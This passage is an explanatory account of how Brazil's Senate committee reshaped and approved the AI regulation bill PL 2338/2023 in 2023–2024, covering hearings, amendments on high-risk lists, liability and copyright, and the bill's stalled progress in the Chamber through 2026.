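Nothing happened to the bill between its filing on 3 May 2023 and 13 July, when Senator Jorge Kajuru asked for it to be processed jointly with the older AI bills. Pacheco then proposed a committee of thirteen senators and thirteen substitutes, which would have up to 120 days to examine every bill related to the jurists' report. The Senate approved Pacheco's request on 15 August and sent the joined bills to the committee the next day.

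In Senado Federal's *Requerimento nº 722, de 2023* (2023), Pacheco justified the request by citing the importance of the subject and the need to consolidate the bills as far as possible. He did not explain why the Senate's permanent committees could not do this. A single committee had the likely advantage of dealing with everything at once. The new committee also included Styvenson Valentim and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, who had proposed older bills.

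On 17 August the members elected Carlos Viana, a senator from Minas Gerais, as chair. The vice-chair was Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who had been science minister in the previous government. Viana named Gomes rapporteur the same day, and the bill formally reached him on 23 August. The bill came from the commission of jurists that Gomes had suggested in 2022.

The committee's work plan, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), described PL 2338/2023 as the most mature proposal on the subject. The plan allowed about ninety days for hearings and fifteen for drafting the report, so the committee would have finished around the end of 2023, but it took almost sixteen months. The Senate must have extended the term, although the bill's procedural history does not mention an extension. Viana was still reading out the 120-day limit when he opened a meeting in April 2024.

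### The jurists explain their report

The committee began its hearings on 17 October 2023 with five of the jurists: Mendes, Mota Alves, Bioni, Maranhão and Sombra. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Mendes argued that AI systems learn from flawed data and that the law must let people discover and correct the resulting errors. She cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black.

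Mota Alves and Bioni answered the complaint that the bill was too detailed and general principles would be enough. Bioni said a principle of non-discrimination would achieve nothing without impact assessments or a right to explanation to put it into practice. Mota Alves argued that Brazilian courts often read even clear laws in unexpected ways, so a vague law would leave people with less certainty.

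Mota Alves also objected to treating PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023 as rivals, arguing that the jurists had worked from the Chamber's text and improved it. He spoke as if the Senate were still reviewing that text and would return it to the Chamber. That description fits a substitute for the Chamber's bill better than it fits the separate bill Pacheco introduced.

Maranhão was more critical, saying that neither bill dealt with the obstacles to investment in Brazilian AI. Foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt for particular tasks, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and he asked whether Brazil wanted to build them or only use them. He suggested more flexible public procurement, easier cooperation between universities and industry, and money from the national science and technology fund. He said the commission had discussed such rules but left them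 out. Gomes later took up part of this in his June 2024 text, which would change the law on the fund to give AI priority.

Sombra warned that small technology companies still knew little about how the bill would affect them. He also suggested labels identifying each company's part in developing a system, which could help divide liability.

No senator questioned the jurists. Pontes opened the hearing and left after Mendes had spoken. Gomes took over and read out two comments and four questions from the public, including what the report's main recommendations were. He complained that critics had been too general. He said nobody had brought him a specific point to change, and one critic he had recently spoken to could not say what the solution was. He asked the jurists to follow the remaining hearings and pass on any specific requests. The session lasted 69 minutes, which was too short to test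 the draft seriously.

The committee heard from health, finance, industry, the courts and other sectors over the next two weeks. Gomes later counted 83 speakers in 14 sessions. The Senate's history of Pacheco's bill lists ten hearings with 69 appearances, so Gomes's 14 sessions probably include the committee's first four meetings, which were not hearings.

### Pontes's rival text

On 28 November 2023, Pontes filed the first amendment to the bill, a substitute for the whole text. It had 22 articles, about half as many as the original bill. Under the substitute, the federal government would fund AI research and training, create a cybersecurity programme and set development targets (Gomes, 2024, *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*). Companies' duties would depend on the probability and severity of harm. The government would choose an authority, and a new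 national AI council would guide and supervise the use of AI.

Pontes had already told the October hearing that a very restrictive law could be out of date the day after publication. At a meeting in April 2024, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he said Brazil would run a greater risk by not using AI than by using it, because it would depend on foreign systems without understanding them well enough to control them. He wanted the law to set rules for lasting matters, such as protecting individuals and supporting research, and to leave the technical assessment of risk open to constant revision. He praised the risk method in PL 2338/2023 but thought his own substitute stated it more objectively.

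He also wanted users to bear some responsibility, arguing that using an AI system changes its algorithm. This is true only of systems that keep learning after release, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

Bioni, one of the jurists, had responded to the worry about outdated law in October by pointing out that the bill let the authority reclassify risks, with companies, civil society and academics taking part. Viana wanted to remove this power. Gomes made a similar argument against him, writing that new uses of AI appear too quickly for Congress to update the list by passing laws.

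Gomes accepted part of Pontes's substitute, including nearly all of its definitions and principles and its idea of a chapter on promoting AI. Instead of a national council, he created a chamber for different sectors of society and a committee of experts and scientists. Because he also kept the detailed rules of PL 2338/2023, the additions from Pontes's shorter bill made the final text longer.

### From the preliminary text to the committee vote

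Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 and invited comments until 8 May. He called it a synthesis of PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023. Bismarck and Canziani, the author and the rapporteur of the Chamber's bill, both attended. Another deputy, Orlando Silva, said he hoped the two houses would agree on the Senate's text. Gomes also thanked three of the jurists, Mendes, Bioni and Mota Alves, who were still helping more than a year after the commission had closed.

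Gomes openly credited the national industry confederation and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, with persuading him to add the chapter on promoting AI. He said that, at the request of several sectors, he had also exempted systems under research that were not yet on the market, and free and open software, provided that they were not high-risk.

Gomes filed his formal report on 7 June and a new version on 18 June. Two senators then asked for more time to study it, and the committee agreed to hold more hearings, which took place from 1 to 3 July. Gomes read out a revised text on 4 July, but the committee postponed its vote on 9 July after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay.

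The bill then moved very little for more than four months, apart from a hearing on self-regulation in September. Brazil held local elections in October, which may explain part of the delay. Gomes presented further revisions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, when the committee approved the text.

By then senators had filed 198 amendments. In the June 18 version, Gomes accepted 16 in full and 13 in part. In the final version, he accepted 27 in full and 58 in part, although amendment no. 183 appears in both groups.

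### What changed from the filed bill

The Senate later adopted the committee's text with one wording change, in article 44, so the committee's final decisions on amendments also held for the Senate text. Gomes explained his choices most fully in the report of 18 June. The table compares his decisions then with those of 5 December.

| Amendment and senator | Proposal | 18 June | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
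| 2, Viana | End the authority's power to update the risk lists | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3, Viana | Take credit scoring off the high-risk list; narrow the entry on biometrics | Partly accepted | Partly accepted |
| 48, Alessandro Vieira | Put credit scoring on the high-risk list | Rejected | Rejected |
| 46, Weverton | Avoid strict liability for all high-risk systems | Partly accepted | Partly accepted |
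| 47, Vieira; 50, Rogério Carvalho | Reverse the burden of proof for vulnerable victims | Accepted | Accepted |
| 44, Chico Rodrigues | Place copyright duties only on developers | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4, Vanderlan Cardoso | Require marks on AI-generated content | Accepted | Accepted |
| 14, Vieira | Apply the duties for general-purpose AI to generative AI | Rejected | Accepted |

Gomes revised almost every entry on the bill's high-risk list so that the list would not cover whole sectors. Medical systems, for example, would count as high-risk only if they posed a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. As Viana had asked, Gomes also cut back the entry on biometric identification, because he thought such systems did not usually cause significant harm. That view is hard to reconcile with Mendes's evidence about arrests, although Gomes's text separately restricted live identification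 in public places.

Gomes contradicted himself on credit scoring. In the analysis, he refused Viana's request and wrote that credit-scoring systems should stay high-risk because they clearly have serious consequences for people. But his text left them off the high-risk list, and he rejected Vieira's proposal to add them. Article 15 instead made credit scoring one of the grounds on which regulators could add a use to the list. For banks, the central bank would presumably decide, because sector regulators would make the final decisions on technical matters in their own markets.

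Under the June text, a bank that scored a loan applicant would therefore not automatically have the extra duties that apply to high-risk systems. If the bank refused the loan, the applicant could still ask for an explanation and a human review, provided the refusal had "relevant legal effects", a term that covers negative legal consequences for fundamental rights and freedoms. The June text also replaced the filed bill's fifteen-day limit for an explanation with a "reasonable period" and left the details to the authority.

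Gomes replaced the filed bill's strict liability and presumed fault with the ordinary rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code. He reasoned that many AI systems were already part of everyday life and that these laws had proved adequate. Weverton had pressed for a narrower use of strict liability. Vieira and Carvalho obtained some protection for victims. If a victim was in a weak position to prove their case, a judge would reverse the burden of proof.

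The change affects consumers least, because the Consumer Defence Code already covered them. A job applicant is more exposed, because she might have to prove the employer's fault unless she could show that she qualified for the reversal or that another strict liability rule applied. Gomes's reasoning is also weaker in her case, because long experience with spelling checkers and spam filters is of little use in judging systems that reject job candidates.

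Gomes's preliminary text left the executive to choose the supervising authority. The government had asked for the data protection authority, the ANPD, and in April Gomes supported the idea on condition that the agency was reorganised and strengthened. By June he had changed the bill to create a national system of regulators coordinated by the ANPD.

Gomes's version gave sector regulators a stronger role than the jurists' version did. He credited health, banking, financial technology and retail associations with persuading him to use the regulators Brazil already had. He also linked the change to PL 21/2020, which had left supervision entirely to sector regulators. The jurists had not opposed such a role, and in October Mendes had described their model as a hybrid of central coordination and sector regulation.

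The filed bill's main copyright rule was its exception for data mining. Gomes thought the earlier proposals had been "very timid" in protecting artists and journalists, and he expanded the copyright rules after talks with the Ministry of Culture. Associations of broadcasters, newspapers and music rights holders had written to the Senate in April 2024 to ask for protection. In July the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at one of the hearings, alongside representatives of Google and the banks.

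Companies that only used AI systems also benefited, because Rodrigues's amendment limited the duties on protected works to the systems' developers. Gomes partly accepted another of Rodrigues's proposals, for supervised trials that would protect creators' pay and their freedom to negotiate.

**General-purpose and generative AI.** The jurists finished their draft within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and Maranhão told senators in October 2023 that the new models had changed the market. Gomes added a section on general-purpose systems, which can perform many different tasks, and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to consider reasonably expected uses when assessing risk. Cardoso's amendment added identifying marks for synthetic content.

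Senators Laércio Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the definition of generative AI because it might cover trivial automated decisions. Gomes kept it, arguing that it matched international practice. He also refused to define the regulated systems by a threshold of computing power, since a fixed figure could soon be obsolete. His last change, in December, was to apply the general-purpose duties to generative AI, a proposal from Vieira that he had rejected in June.

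### The Senate vote and the wait in the Chamber

The Senate approved Gomes's substitute on 10 December 2024. Senators had proposed another 45 amendments in plenary. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The official history of Pacheco's bill gives no vote count, but lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as voting against. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

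The two houses did not quickly reach the agreement Silva had hoped for. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

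On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No vote had been reported by early December 2026.
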